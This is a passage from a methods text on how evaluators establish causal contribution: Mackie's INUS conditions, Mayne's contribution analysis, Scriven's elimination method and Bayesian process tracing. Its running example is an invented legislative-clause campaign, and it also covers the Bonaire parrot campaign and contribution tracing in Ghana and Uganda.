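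Evaluators often leave out that last step. In *Realist evaluation of health promotion interventions*, Malengreaux, Doumont and colleagues reviewed 17 evaluations published between 2010 and 2021, 11 of which revised a theory. None of the 11 compared the revised theory with the original, and only one gave a reason for each change. Readers of the other ten cannot easily tell which parts of the theory survived a test and which the evaluators added after seeing the results.

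## What it means to be one cause among several

The institute's work and the accident may have been parts of one causal package, in which neither was enough on its own. The philosopher John Mackie worked out what it means to call something a cause in such cases, and Mayne later used his answer to explain what a contribution claim means.

### Mackie's house fire

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagines experts who investigate a house fire and conclude that a short circuit caused it. They know that the short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also know that it was not sufficient, because it would not have caused the fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie argues that the experts mean the short circuit was an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions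 that was itself unnecessary but sufficient for the fire.

| Word | In the house fire | In the clause example |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | The short circuit alone would not have started the fire | The institute's draft alone would not have won the clause |
| Necessary | The flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler would not have started the fire without the short circuit | A willing sponsor and the accident would not have won the clause without the draft |
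| Unnecessary | An oil stove could have started a fire | A staff draft and the coalition could have won the clause |
| Sufficient | The short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were enough together | The institute's draft, the sponsor and the accident were enough together |

"Necessary" is the easiest of these words to misread. Here it means that the package would not be sufficient without the draft, though the outcome may have been possible without either. Mackie adds that something else could sometimes take the place of that particular part of the package. If another institute had equally good wording ready, the clause did not depend on this institute.

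The clause example has this logical form:

The clause passes if and only if (A and B and C) or (D and E).

A is the institute's draft, B is the sponsor, and C is the accident. D is the staff draft, and E is a coalition pressing for it. Each package must be minimal, meaning that every part is needed for the package to be sufficient. If the accident would have led the sponsor to write her own clause, B and C would be enough alone, and A would drop out of the formula. An evaluator who calls the institute an INUS condition therefore still has to answer the counterfactual question of whether the sponsor and the accident would have been enough without the draft.

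The evaluator does not have to list every condition in every package. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who it is. According to *Reductive INUS theory*, theories of this kind aim to define causation between types of event. The experts can leave gaps in their account of the fire because people have seen many short circuits and many fires, but evaluators have seen few campaigns for reporting clauses, so they have much less reason to believe that a particular package was sufficient.

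### When both packages are complete

Suppose all five conditions were in place when the legislature voted. The institute's draft was a necessary part of a complete package, so it was an INUS condition. But the staff and the coalition would still have won the clause without the draft. The institute can therefore truthfully say that the draft was part of what was sufficient for the clause, but not that it made a difference to whether the clause passed.

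Mackie did not think being an INUS condition was enough to make something the cause of a particular event. Someone who says that A caused P usually claims four things: A is at least an INUS condition of P, A was present, the rest of its package was present, and no package without A was complete. When both packages are complete, the fourth claim is false of the institute.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when two or more events would each have been enough to produce it. In Mackie's example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette in the same place. Mackie notes that people hesitate to say that either one caused the fire, but he allows them to adopt a rule that both did. Legal theorists use such a rule, the NESS test, which asks whether something was a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers,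 2021) treats the test as another formulation of Mackie's intuition. If two arsonists light separate fires and either would have destroyed the house, the test counts both as causes, so neither can escape liability by pointing to the other. The test is sensible for assigning blame, but a funder may instead want to know what its money changed.

Mackie also considers pre-emption, the problem raised by the man in the desert. He takes an example from Michael Scriven, who also devised the elimination method for evaluators. At four o'clock a man's condition guarantees a stroke that will kill him at five, but an unrelated heart attack kills him at five instead. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, the stroke's package was never complete, so Mackie can say that the heart attack caused the death. He likewise concludes that two criminals, Smith and Jones, caused their crime, even though their boss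 would have sent other people if they had not committed it.

The institute may have been in the position of Smith and Jones. Perhaps the coalition stopped pressing for the staff draft when it heard that a sponsor had taken up the institute's wording, but would otherwise have carried on and won.

| What happened | Would the clause have passed without the institute? | Did the institute cause it, on Mackie's account? |
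|---|---|---|
| Only the institute's package was complete | No | Yes |
| Both packages were complete | Yes | Unclear |
| The coalition stood down because the institute's draft was moving | Yes | Yes |
| No accident happened, and the coalition won with the staff draft | Yes | No |

Mackie's full account handles pre-emption better than comparing outcomes with and without the institute, which gives the same answer in the last three rows. The label "INUS condition" helps much less, because it fits both the institute's draft and the staff draft in every row, including the one where the coalition abandoned the staff draft.

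The evaluator needs a detailed account of events to tell the rows apart. An evaluator who records only that a staff draft existed and a coalition supported it will think that both packages were complete. An email in which the coalition's director tells members to stop lobbying would show that one was incomplete.

The evaluator should also check whether the institute was part of both packages. Mackie describes a cricketer who is both a good batsman and the wicket-keeper, the fielder who takes catches behind the batsman. An injury keeps him from playing, and his substitute drops a vital catch. The loss of his batting and the dropped catch were each enough to lose the match, but the team would have won without the injury. Likewise, if the institute wrote the sponsor's draft and also supplied the data that held the coalition together, the clause depended on the institute even though both packages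 were complete.

### Almost anything present can qualify

A house fire started by a short circuit also needs oxygen. Similarly, the clause needed a legislature in session, a chair well enough to attend and a state with operators to regulate. Each of these background conditions is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together are sufficient for the outcome, but discovering them would not justify funding an evaluation.

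For Mackie, what counts as a cause depends on what it is supposed to explain. If a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation, the radiation may explain why he has cancer now and did not before. But it cannot explain why he has cancer when other men exposed to the same dose do not. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the causal field. Anything present throughout the field is part of the background and cannot be the cause.

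An evaluator studying the clause might ask why this legislature acted this year and not earlier. The accident is then a candidate cause, but a chair who has held the post for ten years is not. If the evaluator instead asks why this state acted when other states with similar accidents did not, the accident becomes background and the institute's draft looks more important. Mackie admits that the choice of what to treat as background is generally arbitrary. An institute could therefore choose the comparison that makes its own work look most important, unless the evaluator fixes the question before collecting evidence.

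Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, uses probability to distinguish causes from mere enablers. He defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding a factor would bring about the outcome in a case where both were absent. Striking a match scores high because there is nearly always enough oxygen for it to light a fire, while oxygen scores low because there is seldom anyone striking a match. This fits common sense, but to apply the measure to the clause, an evaluator would need to know how often supplying draft wording leads to a clause in legislatures that had neither, which a single vote cannot show.

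### No measure of size

If the draft, the sponsor and the accident were all needed, the formula gives no basis for ranking them. The institute may have spent 18 months on its draft while the sponsor spent an afternoon on the clause, but the package would have failed if either had been missing.

The formula also deals only with things that either happen or do not. Mackie recognised that many causal statements concern amounts, such as how far a metal bar expands as it gets hotter, and he regarded necessity and sufficiency as special cases of this more complicated relationship. An evaluator can therefore use the formula to ask whether the institute helped win the clause, but not to estimate how many accidents the clause prevented.

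Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, acknowledges that contribution analysis does not by itself estimate the relative importance of causes or the size of their effects. He discusses ways to judge importance but thinks there are probably no quantitative answers. Commissioners kept asking how much an intervention had contributed, so he also worked with Giel Ton and others on contribution scores, which rank causes by importance.

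### How Mayne came to causal packages

Mayne introduced contribution analysis in 1999 to help officials make better use of performance data they already had. According to Nielsen and Lemire, he considered counterfactual designs the best way to establish a cause at the time, but grew more sceptical of them from about 2008. In 2011 he wrote that contribution analysis does not rely on a counterfactual argument, and based its conclusions on probability instead.

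Mayne (2012) proposed in *Making causal claims* that an intervention has made a difference if it was a necessary part of a causal package, a set of causes that together were sufficient for the result. He called such an intervention a contributory cause, and he saw a theory of change as a model of how such a cause works. In the five-link theory for the clause, the package would include the readers' trust in the institute and the chair's willingness to allow a vote, as well as the briefing. An evaluator who thinks this way will investigate those conditions as parts of the cause.

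Mayne kept revising his view. In 2014 he and Befani combined the search for a causal process with probabilities that express how confident an evaluator should be. In his last paper on the subject, he wrote that he had always found discussions of mechanisms confusing, and he presented causal packages as a different way to think about causes. Nielsen and Lemire point out that he was a practitioner and worked out most of the theory after he had developed the method.

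Palenberg's *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (2023) distinguishes four accounts of causation that bear on the method: counterfactual, generative, INUS and probabilistic. It describes how Mayne added INUS conditions and probability to contribution analysis, and how Mayne's thinking changed on whether the method could or should answer counterfactual questions. Nielsen and Lemire summarise Palenberg as finding the generative account central to the method. Palenberg concludes that evaluators can combine elements of the different accounts flexibly.

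This flexibility makes the word "contributed" ambiguous. Suppose both packages were complete and the final bill used the institute's wording. The institute was a cause on the generative account, because an evaluator can trace its wording into the law. It was also an INUS condition, and its draft may have raised the probability of a clause when the campaign began. On a simple counterfactual test, it did not cause the clause to pass. All four verdicts fit the same facts, so an evaluator who reports a contribution should say which kind they mean.

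Mayne's use of "made a difference" adds to the confusion. David Lewis also thought that causes make a difference, but he meant "a difference from what would have happened without it", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains. Most funders would probably read the phrase his way. Mackie, whose 1974 book Mayne drew on, also used a counterfactual. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* summarises what he took to be central to the ordinary idea of a cause: in the circumstances, the effect would not have occurred without it.

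Mayne's definition also leaves out Mackie's requirement that no other package of causes was complete. Mayne's procedure tells evaluators to account for other influences, but *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (Mayne 2019) gives causes outside the theory of change only a limited role in reaching a contribution claim. In the case of the clause, the staff draft and the coalition are outside the theory of change, yet they determine whether the institute was needed.

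The evaluator Rick Davies liked Mayne's definition but objected when Mayne relaxed it to "likely" necessary and "likely" sufficient, because this made contribution easier to claim. He quotes another evaluator, Michael Patton, who had a similar worry that contribution is so weak a criterion that evaluators will almost always find it. The objection seems right when the term is used loosely, but a strict evaluator could still reject the institute's claim by showing that the sponsor had finished her own text before the institute's draft arrived.

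### Whether a contribution claim can guide funding

A funder choosing between grants needs to know how much difference each is likely to make. Suppose it can pay for a campaign in one of two states. In either state, there is a 30 per cent chance of both a willing sponsor and a publicised accident, and only the campaign would supply the wording that is also needed. Without the campaign, a staff draft and a coalition have a 50 per cent chance of winning the clause in the first state and a 5 per cent chance in the second.

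If the two routes are independent, the clause fails only when both routes fail. In the first state, the grant raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 1 − (0.70 × 0.50) = 0.65, a gain of 15 percentage points. In the second, it raises the chance from 0.05 to 1 − (0.70 × 0.95) = 0.335, a gain of 28.5 points. The second grant does nearly twice as much good if the clauses are equally valuable and the grants cost the same.

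Contribution claims could hide the difference between the two campaigns. If both succeed with the help of a sponsor and an accident, evaluators can write the same claim about each. A funder that rewards such claims may even prefer the first state, where the clause passes about twice as often, so the institute can claim to have contributed to more victories.

Mayne replied that in complex settings nobody can isolate an intervention from the conditions around it, in practice or in theory. The probabilities in the example are invented, and an evaluator could not recover them from one vote. Ton adds that contribution analysis would help organisations learn and adapt while their work is still under way. If the institute learns that its draft mattered because the accident left staff with no time to write their own, it can keep wording ready for the next accident without knowing whether the draft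 added 15 percentage points or 28.

That is a good answer for the institute, but the funder still has to choose a state. If it cannot measure the difference a grant will make, it has to guess, and it cannot infer from a contribution claim alone what would happen without the grant. The explanation behind the claim can help much more. If evaluators have learned that drafts matter when there is a sponsor but no staff text, the funder can check for those conditions before it commits any money.

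Evaluators could make their reports more useful to funders by describing how close the other package was to completion. They might find that the coalition already had enough votes, or that it would probably have won the clause two years later. Either finding would rest on judgement, but the funder would learn more from it than from the statement that the institute contributed.

Funders can also go wrong by considering one grant at a time. When both packages are complete, the clause survives if either the institute or the coalition is missing, but not if both are. Two funders who each concluded that their own grant had made no difference could both withdraw from the next campaign and lose it. A funder that supports both groups should therefore estimate what the two grants achieve together as well as what each adds to the other.

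## Ruling out rival causes by the traces they leave

A staff draft, an accident, a coalition and an institute's campaign would each have got the clause into the bill in a different way, so each should have left different evidence. Michael Scriven built an evaluation method on this idea, calling it the modus operandi method in a 1974 chapter. He later developed it into general elimination methodology, which he presents in *A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology* (2008) as the logic behind every causal claim.

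### How the method works

*The Qualitative Method of Impact Analysis* (Mohr, 1999) describes the 1970s version, in which each possible cause has a known "signature", made up of the chain of events by which the cause would produce the effect and other events that tend to accompany it. For example, a mechanic can feel certain hoses to find out whether a stuck thermostat is making a car overheat. The evaluator concludes that the programme was the cause if its signature is present and those of the other possible causes are absent.

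The 2008 version has four steps:

1. List the possible causes of this type of outcome.
2. For each one, write down its modus operandi, the sequence of events or set of conditions that must be present if that cause was at work.
3. Search the facts of the case for each sequence.
4. Keep only the causes whose sequence is complete. If more than one remains, Scriven calls them co-causes.

Scriven assumes that every event above the microscopic scale has a cause, so something must remain once the evaluator has ruled out everything else. He also notes that a list of possible causes can be more or less specific. In a murder case, detectives might list possible motives or particular suspects. For the clause, "the majority leader gave the sponsor her clause in return for her vote on the budget" is easier to check than "pressure from party leaders", which is too vague, because if it is true, the sponsor's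 position on the budget should have changed.

Scriven worked on an evaluation of aid to very poor farmers in East Africa. The evaluators found that the farmers' welfare improved after the aid arrived and stayed higher for a few years. They then checked for more than a dozen other possible causes, including good weather, higher milk prices, money sent home by relatives, and government help that had reached the villages.

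### Why a coroner needs no control group

A coroner can establish that a man died of a heart attack without comparing him with similar men who did not have one. Engineers explain mechanical failures in much the same way. Scriven argues that evaluators can do this too, and that even randomized trials depend on ruling out other causes, which they do through random assignment. He adds that people in social trials can usually work out which group they are in, so the trial does not rule out the effects of that knowledge.

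Mohr also points out that scientists established without a randomized trial on humans that smoking causes lung cancer. This example supports his case against requiring trials, but it is weak support for looking at traces. Researchers had compared smokers with non-smokers, and he observes that people kept asking how smoking causes cancer because its signature remained obscure.

The coroner also depends on earlier comparisons, because doctors learned the signs of a heart attack by studying many other patients. Mohr accepts that this research may have used control groups, but argues that the coroner does not use one to explain this particular death. He is right, but an evaluator without a similar body of research has to guess what traces a cause would leave.

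### The suspects in the clause example

Suppose an evaluator obtains the committee's files, the sponsor's emails and the coalition's letters. The findings below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Possible cause | Traces it should have left | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's campaign | The sponsor's office has the institute's draft before it writes the clause, and the clause borrows from it | The draft arrived in month eight, and the clause, written in month ten, repeats its unusual definition of a serious accident |
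| A clause that committee staff had already drafted | A staff draft older than the campaign, and later versions based on it | A staff memo from the previous year suggests reports within 30 days, but nobody developed it further |
| The accident | Members who had ignored the subject take it up soon afterwards and mention the accident | The sponsor, who had never raised reporting before, asked her staff for options four days after the accident in month nine |
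| The coalition | The coalition asks for the clause before the committee adopts it, and members respond | Its letters ask for higher fines and do not mention reporting until after the committee's vote |

The evaluator would rule out the staff draft and the coalition, and keep the institute and the accident as possible causes. TASO's *General Elimination Methodology* compares this reasoning with two tests from process tracing: "hoop" tests, which a cause must pass to remain a possible explanation, and "smoking gun" tests, which can confirm a cause.

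### Parrots on Bonaire

In *Qualitative impact evaluation of a social marketing campaign for conservation*, Salazar, Mills and Verissimo applied the method to a 1998 social marketing campaign to save the lora, a threatened parrot, on the Caribbean island of Bonaire. Social marketing uses advertising techniques to change behaviour for the public good. The campaign used posters, songs and church sermons to tell islanders about the threat to the bird and the laws on owning, catching and selling it. Surveys counted 294 loras in 1998 and 1,023 in 2018, according to Dunning (2018) in *Social marketing campaigns can help threatened wildlife species recover*.

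TASO's *General Elimination Methodology Case Study* goes through the steps. The researchers first read reports about the parrot and listed 29 factors that might have affected its numbers. They then held eight interviews with 33 people in total, including vets, game wardens, educators and local residents. The interviewees sorted cards to show which factors they thought had affected the parrots, and explained how. The researchers kept a factor only if at least two-thirds of the interviewees considered it a cause. Eighteen factors passed, 12 of which had helped the parrots.

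The researchers compared those 12 factors with government reports and other documents, which supported nine and contradicted one. They dropped the other two because they found no evidence either way. The nine formed three causal chains, which began with social marketing, lessons in schools and changes in environmental law. Salazar and colleagues concluded that law enforcement, social marketing and education had probably combined to reduce poaching and the demand for pet parrots.

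The conclusion is plausible, but the researchers eliminated most of the rejected factors by a vote. They discarded 11 factors because too few people believed in them, whereas Scriven's method rules out a cause when its trace is missing. A real cause that most islanders had not noticed would also have been discarded. The three surviving chains share their last steps, less demand and less poaching, so a fall in poaching is consistent with any of them. Readers can't tell whether the parrots would have recovered without the 1998 campaign.

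Salazar, who led the research for her master's thesis, praised the method as quick and inexpensive. TASO found few published applications, most of them in conservation. Sharkey (2025), in *The value of qualitative approaches to impact evaluation in biodiversity*, explains that a reliable comparison is often impractical in that field. So few applications provide little basis for judging how often the method gives the right answer.

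### When the real cause is not on the list

Suppose the largest operators already reported accidents to their insurers within 72 hours, and privately asked the committee chair to impose the same cost on their smaller competitors. An evaluator who never thought of this possibility would not look for its traces, and could rule out every rival cause on the list while still missing the real one.

Scriven answers that investigators work with the list of possible causes they have and extend it when necessary. That is reasonable for a coroner, because doctors know most of the ways people die, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways clauses get into bills. Mohr thinks an evaluator can never legitimately claim to have eliminated all other causes.

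Suppose the clause had exactly one cause. Before looking at the evidence, the evaluator gives the institute a 20 per cent chance of being that cause, the three rivals 60 per cent between them, and something not on the list 20 per cent. If the evidence rules out the three rivals and does nothing else, the institute's chance rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.20) = 50 per cent, but so does the chance of an unlisted cause.

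To do better, the evaluator needs to find traces that the institute's campaign would have left but an unlisted cause probably would not. Mohr therefore relies more on finding the programme's signature than on eliminating rival causes. The copied definition is such a trace, since operators lobbying the chair would have had no obvious reason to use the institute's wording. The evaluator can also improve the list of rival causes by studying how other states adopted similar clauses and by interviewing opponents of this one, who have little reason to credit the institute.

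### Causes that act together

The institute and the accident both have complete sets of traces, so Scriven would call them co-causes. That label does not show whether both were necessary for the clause. Scriven does not think it has to, because something can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, as in the desert example. Mohr likewise argues that ruling out every other cause does not show what would have happened without the remaining one.

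White and Phillips, by contrast, advise evaluators to write rival hypotheses as counterfactuals. A funder would find this more useful, but counterfactuals are harder to assess from traces, because only events that happened leave traces.

An evaluator can also wrongly rule out a cause that contributed only in combination with another. The coalition's letters suggest that it did not win the clause by itself, but it may have persuaded the chair to hold a vote on the bill, and without a vote the institute's draft would have failed. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator has to list combinations of causes as well as single ones, and work out what traces each would leave. Four causes give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities, including each cause alone, so the evaluator would have to pick the few that seem most likely.

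### Missing and misleading traces

A missing trace rules out a cause only if the cause would have left it and the evaluator would have found it. If the coalition's director had phoned the chair, the coalition's letters would not show it. Well-connected groups may have less need to put requests in writing, while an institute that reports to funders has good reason to save its emails. The surviving evidence may therefore favour the institute even if everyone is honest. The evaluator should record the coalition as untested rather than eliminated, then look for indirect traces, such as calendar entries or a sudden change in the chair's position.

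Traces that survive can be hard to interpret, because evaluators know much less about political influence than mechanics know about engines. The institute may have taken its unusual definition from another state's law, which the sponsor's staff could have found themselves. Even if the staff did copy the definition from the institute, that would not explain why legislators voted for it.

Mohr tried to extend the method to people's reasons. He argues that people act on whichever reason is strongest, sometimes without being aware of it, and that an evaluator can look for signs of that reason. His example is a police crackdown on speeding. An evaluator who thinks drivers slowed down because they feared the police would have to show that the drivers had this fear, that it was stronger than their other reasons, that there were other signs of it, and that they were deliberately keeping to the speed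 limit.

Mohr accepts the objection that a conclusion about someone's reasons must usually be speculative in the end. He replies that all methods have weaknesses, and that researchers who use the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance also make errors. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce a false positive, but nobody knows how often evaluators misread a legislator's reasons.

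### Biases in favour of the intervention

White and Phillips compared general elimination methodology with realist evaluation, process tracing and contribution analysis, and found that they have a common core. The evaluator sets out how the intervention should have worked, adds other possible explanations, and collects evidence for and against each. White and Phillips turned this into a framework in which evaluators:

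- state which change they want to explain;
- write a theory of change;
- plan how to collect and analyse the data;
- identify alternative explanations;
- check each explanation, link by link, against the facts.

They place participatory methods in a separate group. In one such method, Most Significant Change, participants tell stories about changes in their lives, and panels select the most important stories. These can be useful evidence, but the people who collect them do not systematically test rival explanations.

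White and Phillips argue that following the steps is not enough, because evaluations that rely mostly on interviews will probably overestimate an intervention's effect unless evaluators guard against bias. Some of the bias comes from the people they interview. In a study in Ghana, users of new cooking stoves reported better health even though the stoves had not reduced their exposure to harmful fumes. They may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, although a placebo effect is also possible. Organisations also exaggerate their own importance. The World Bank typically dated the start of a country's economic reforms from its own first loan, overlooking years of earlier efforts.

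Evaluators have biases too. They may hope for another contract, or have become friendly with the staff whose work they are judging. White and Phillips also describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a conversation but could each see only one of the two speakers. Most thought the speaker they could see had played the larger part. An evaluator who mainly interviews the institute's staff may likewise overestimate the institute's part, and will probably hear about many traces of its influence and few rival causes.

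White and Phillips see little or no value in asking a programme's beneficiaries directly what caused a change. This counts against the card-sorting exercise on Bonaire, although the researchers checked its results against documents. White and Phillips recommend deciding in advance whose views to seek, recording interviews, and having several team members take notes and compare them.

They also recommend a dated chronology, which can expose a supposed cause that came after its effect. But they warn that people sometimes act on what they expect to happen. If the coalition knew the institute was about to send its draft, it may have left reporting out of its letters for that reason, and the evaluator would have been wrong to read the omission as a lack of interest.

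## Process tracing and how much a piece of evidence should count

The institute's unusual definition is better evidence than a thank-you letter from the sponsor, and process tracing is a way to work out how much better. It uses evidence about the steps between cause and outcome to test a causal claim about a single case. Researchers developed the method to explain historical events, and Befani and Mayne adapted it for evaluators. In their account, the number of observations matters much less than how probable each one was.

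### Four tests

Process tracers usually sort evidence into four tests, according to how passing or failing each one affects a claim. An example is the claim that the sponsor's staff used the institute's draft to write the clause.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence changes confidence in a claim only slightly, whether or not it is found. The sponsor's warm letter is an example, and its absence would mean just as little because sponsors sometimes forget to thank people whose drafts they copied.

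A claim must pass a hoop test to remain a serious possibility. If the staff used the draft, their files should show that they had it before they wrote the clause. The lack of such a record would nearly rule out the claim. Finding one would show only that the claim is still possible, because staff ignore many of the drafts they receive.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms the claim, while failing it weakens the claim only slightly. The copied definition is a smoking gun because the staff probably wouldn't have come up with it themselves. If the definition were missing, they might still have used the draft and reworded it.

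A doubly decisive test can either confirm or reject a hypothesis. A complete version history of the clause would provide such a test, because it would show whether the first version was the institute's file. Evaluators seldom have evidence this strong. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, observes that early writing on process tracing concentrated on the extremes, while much of the evidence in real cases is closer to straw-in-the-wind evidence.

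Befani and Mayne use an imagined programme to show how the tests work together. Teachers are trained to give girls more support, and the girls' test scores then rise. The first hoop tests are whether many teachers received the training and whether the girls' opinions of their teachers are at least neutral. Passing either test would not show that the training worked, partly because girls may be afraid to criticise a teacher, but failing either would nearly rule out the training as a cause. A rival explanation is that a garment factory closed, which gave the girls time to study. This explanation holds only if the factory did close, it had employed many girls, and their families did not find them other work.

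If both explanations survive, the evaluator looks for smoking-gun evidence for each. Confirming one does not rule out the other, since the training and the closure may both have helped. Befani and Mayne intended these tests for the later steps of contribution analysis, because Mayne's method did not specify how to judge the strength of evidence.

### From tests to likelihood ratios

Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, describes earlier attempts to sort the tests by whether passing was necessary or sufficient to confirm a claim. In a legislature, passing is rarely strictly necessary or sufficient, because staff lose emails and two people can borrow the same phrase from a third. The tests' names also cause confusion. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, recalls that people in her workshops tended to mix up hoop tests and smoking guns, which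 helped convince her that evaluators needed the mathematics behind the tests.

The strength of any test depends on two probabilities: how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is useless. Bayes' rule then shows how far to change one's mind:

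odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the evaluator, before opening the files, assigns a probability of 0.30 to the claim that the staff used the draft. This is the prior, and the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

The evaluator then finds a dated email showing that the staff had the draft in time. The chance of finding such a record is 0.95 if they used the draft and 0.50 if they did not, because the institute sent its draft to many offices. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, which raises the odds to 0.81. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.81 / 1.81 = 0.45. If the evaluator had searched and found no record, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1, and the probability would have dropped to 0.04.

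Next, the evaluator sees that the clause copies the institute's unusual definition. Staff often rewrite outside drafts, so the chance of this is only 0.40 even if they used the draft. If they did not, the chance is 0.04, since they might have taken the definition from another state's law. The ratio of the two chances is 10, so the odds that staff used the draft rise from 0.81 to 8.1, and the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.89.

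The next table applies each kind of test separately to the prior of 0.30. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Evidence | Probability if the staff used the draft | Probability if they did not | 0.30 becomes, if found | 0.30 becomes, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A warm letter from the sponsor | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Hoop | A record that the staff had the draft in time | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
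| Smoking gun | The copied definition | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Doubly decisive | A version history that starts with the institute's file | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

If the staff used the draft, the dated email was more than twice as likely as the copied definition, yet it raises confidence in their having used it far less. Evaluators can easily misjudge how much such evidence should count, because evidence that fits a claim very well may fit the rival explanations almost as well.

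The final probability also depends on the prior. The email and the definition have a combined ratio of 1.9 × 10 = 19, which would move a sceptic from 0.05 to 0.50, and someone who began at 0.50 to 0.95. If evaluators publish the ratio as well as the final figure, readers can apply it to their own priors.

A final figure of 0.89 measures confidence that the staff used the draft, though it is also easy to misread as 89 per cent of the credit. The figure would be the same whether the staff took one definition from the draft or the entire clause.

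### From "used" to "needed"

A funder may care less about whether the staff used the draft than about whether the clause would have passed without it. Suppose an evaluator tests the claim that it would not have passed, again starting from a probability of 0.30. If the claim is true, the chance of copied wording is still 0.40. But the claim can be false in two ways: the staff may have ignored the draft, or they may have used it when the coalition would have won the clause anyway. In the second case, copied wording is just as likely as if the draft had been essential, so the chance of seeing it when the claim is false rises from 0.04 to, say, 0.20. The ratio of the two chances therefore falls from 10 to 2. If the ratio for the dated email is still 1.9, the evaluator ends at 0.62 instead of 0.89.

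Even 0.62 is too high. The clause could hardly have needed a draft that nobody used, so an evaluator who gives 0.30 to "the staff used the draft" should give less to "the clause needed the draft". If a draft that the staff used had an even chance of being needed, the stronger claim starts at half of 0.30, or 0.15. Neither the email nor the definition bears on whether the draft was needed, so that chance should stay even, and the stronger claim finishes at half of 0.89, or about 0.45.

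The evaluator also needs evidence about what would have happened without the institute's draft. Suppose an aide wrote during the final week that the office had no time to draft its own text and would drop the subject if the institute's text was unsuitable. One such message would be more useful to the funder than any number of copied phrases. If the chance of finding it is 0.30 when the draft was essential and 0.05 when it was not, the ratio is 6, and confidence rises from 0.45 to 0.83.

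### Two witnesses with one story

An evaluator can safely multiply likelihood ratios only when one piece of evidence does not make another more likely for reasons unrelated to the claim. Suppose an aide says that the office worked from the institute's draft. The chance that she would say this is 0.80 if it is true and, because she likes the institute and wants to be kind, 0.40 if it is false. The ratio is 2, which would raise a prior of 0.30 to 0.46. If a second aide gives the same account from his own memory of the drafting, and has not discussed it with her, the evaluator can multiply 2 by 2 to get a combined ratio of 4, which would raise the same prior to 0.63.

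But perhaps he was on leave that month and is repeating what she told him over lunch. He would then give the same account whether or not it was true. Once the evaluator has heard the first aide, the second interview has a ratio of about 1, and confidence should stay at 0.46. The correct ratio for a second piece of evidence is

P(second piece, given the first, if the claim is true) / P(second piece, given the first, if the claim is false)

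where P means "the probability of". Ignoring this can have absurd results. If ten aides had all heard the story at the same lunch, multiplying their ratios would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and a confidence of 0.998, all based on one person's memory.

Evaluators have good reason to combine evidence when they can. Befani gives the example of similar pieces of evidence that each have a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. One piece raises a prior of 0.5 only to 0.6, but six independent pieces raise it to 0.92 and ten to more than 0.98. She argues that people usually underestimate the combined strength of weak evidence. For the same reason, an evaluator can make a claim look much better supported than it is by calling interviews independent when they are not.

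Witnesses' accounts may also be independent of each other if a claim is true but not if it is false. Befani suggests that employees of a failed programme may have more reason to agree on a positive story before their interviews than employees of a successful one. Matching positive accounts would then be weak evidence of success, even though employees of successful programmes had given theirs independently.

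Her main example shows how hard the problem is to avoid. One organisation may have used another's publication when it wrote its strategy. She considers three observations, starting from a prior of 0.5:

- the two documents broadly agree (0.95 if the publication had influence, 0.50 if not);
- they share large amounts of identical text (0.50 against 0.05);
- the authors of the publication had shared confidential drafts with the other organisation (0.70 against 0.15).

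Multiplying all three takes confidence to almost 0.99. She assumes independence only for illustration and acknowledges that the observations are probably connected. Two documents with long identical passages will almost always broadly agree, so the agreement adds next to nothing once the evaluator has seen those passages. Removing it cuts the odds from about 89 to 1 to about 47 to 1. Confidence is still 0.98, but if the other evidence were weaker, counting the agreement separately could change the conclusion.

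Befani's remedy is to bundle connected pieces of evidence and estimate one pair of probabilities for the bundle. The alternative is to estimate the probabilities for each piece given the pieces before it. This is correct in theory, but she has found it mostly impractical because people give inconsistent estimates when the order changes.

### Contribution tracing in Ghana and Uganda

Befani and the evaluator Gavin Stedman-Bryce combined process tracing with Bayes' rule in a method they called contribution tracing. *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2016) demonstrates it on the Universal Health Care campaign in Ghana, which tried to influence the country's health policy. The evaluator starts with a precise contribution claim, uses explicit criteria to choose what data to collect, and measures how much confidence the data justify. A symbolic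 "contribution trial" helps the evaluator weigh the claim.

Befani recalls that the method began when she reworked an evaluation by Stedman-Bryce, which grew out of work at the charity Oxfam, to imagine what a Bayesian version could look like. Someone who reworks an existing evaluation already knows what the evidence was when they judge how likely it was, so the Ghana case is better for showing how to do the calculations than for showing how well they work.

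The second early case is an evaluation by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation, of the Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group's efforts to influence policy. In *Clearing the fog*, Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016) use this evaluation to show how an evaluator can write a contribution claim as a process and tie each step to particular pieces of evidence. They argue that an estimate of net effect cannot capture everything involved in a policy change, so evaluators should instead establish whether a clearly defined process took place.

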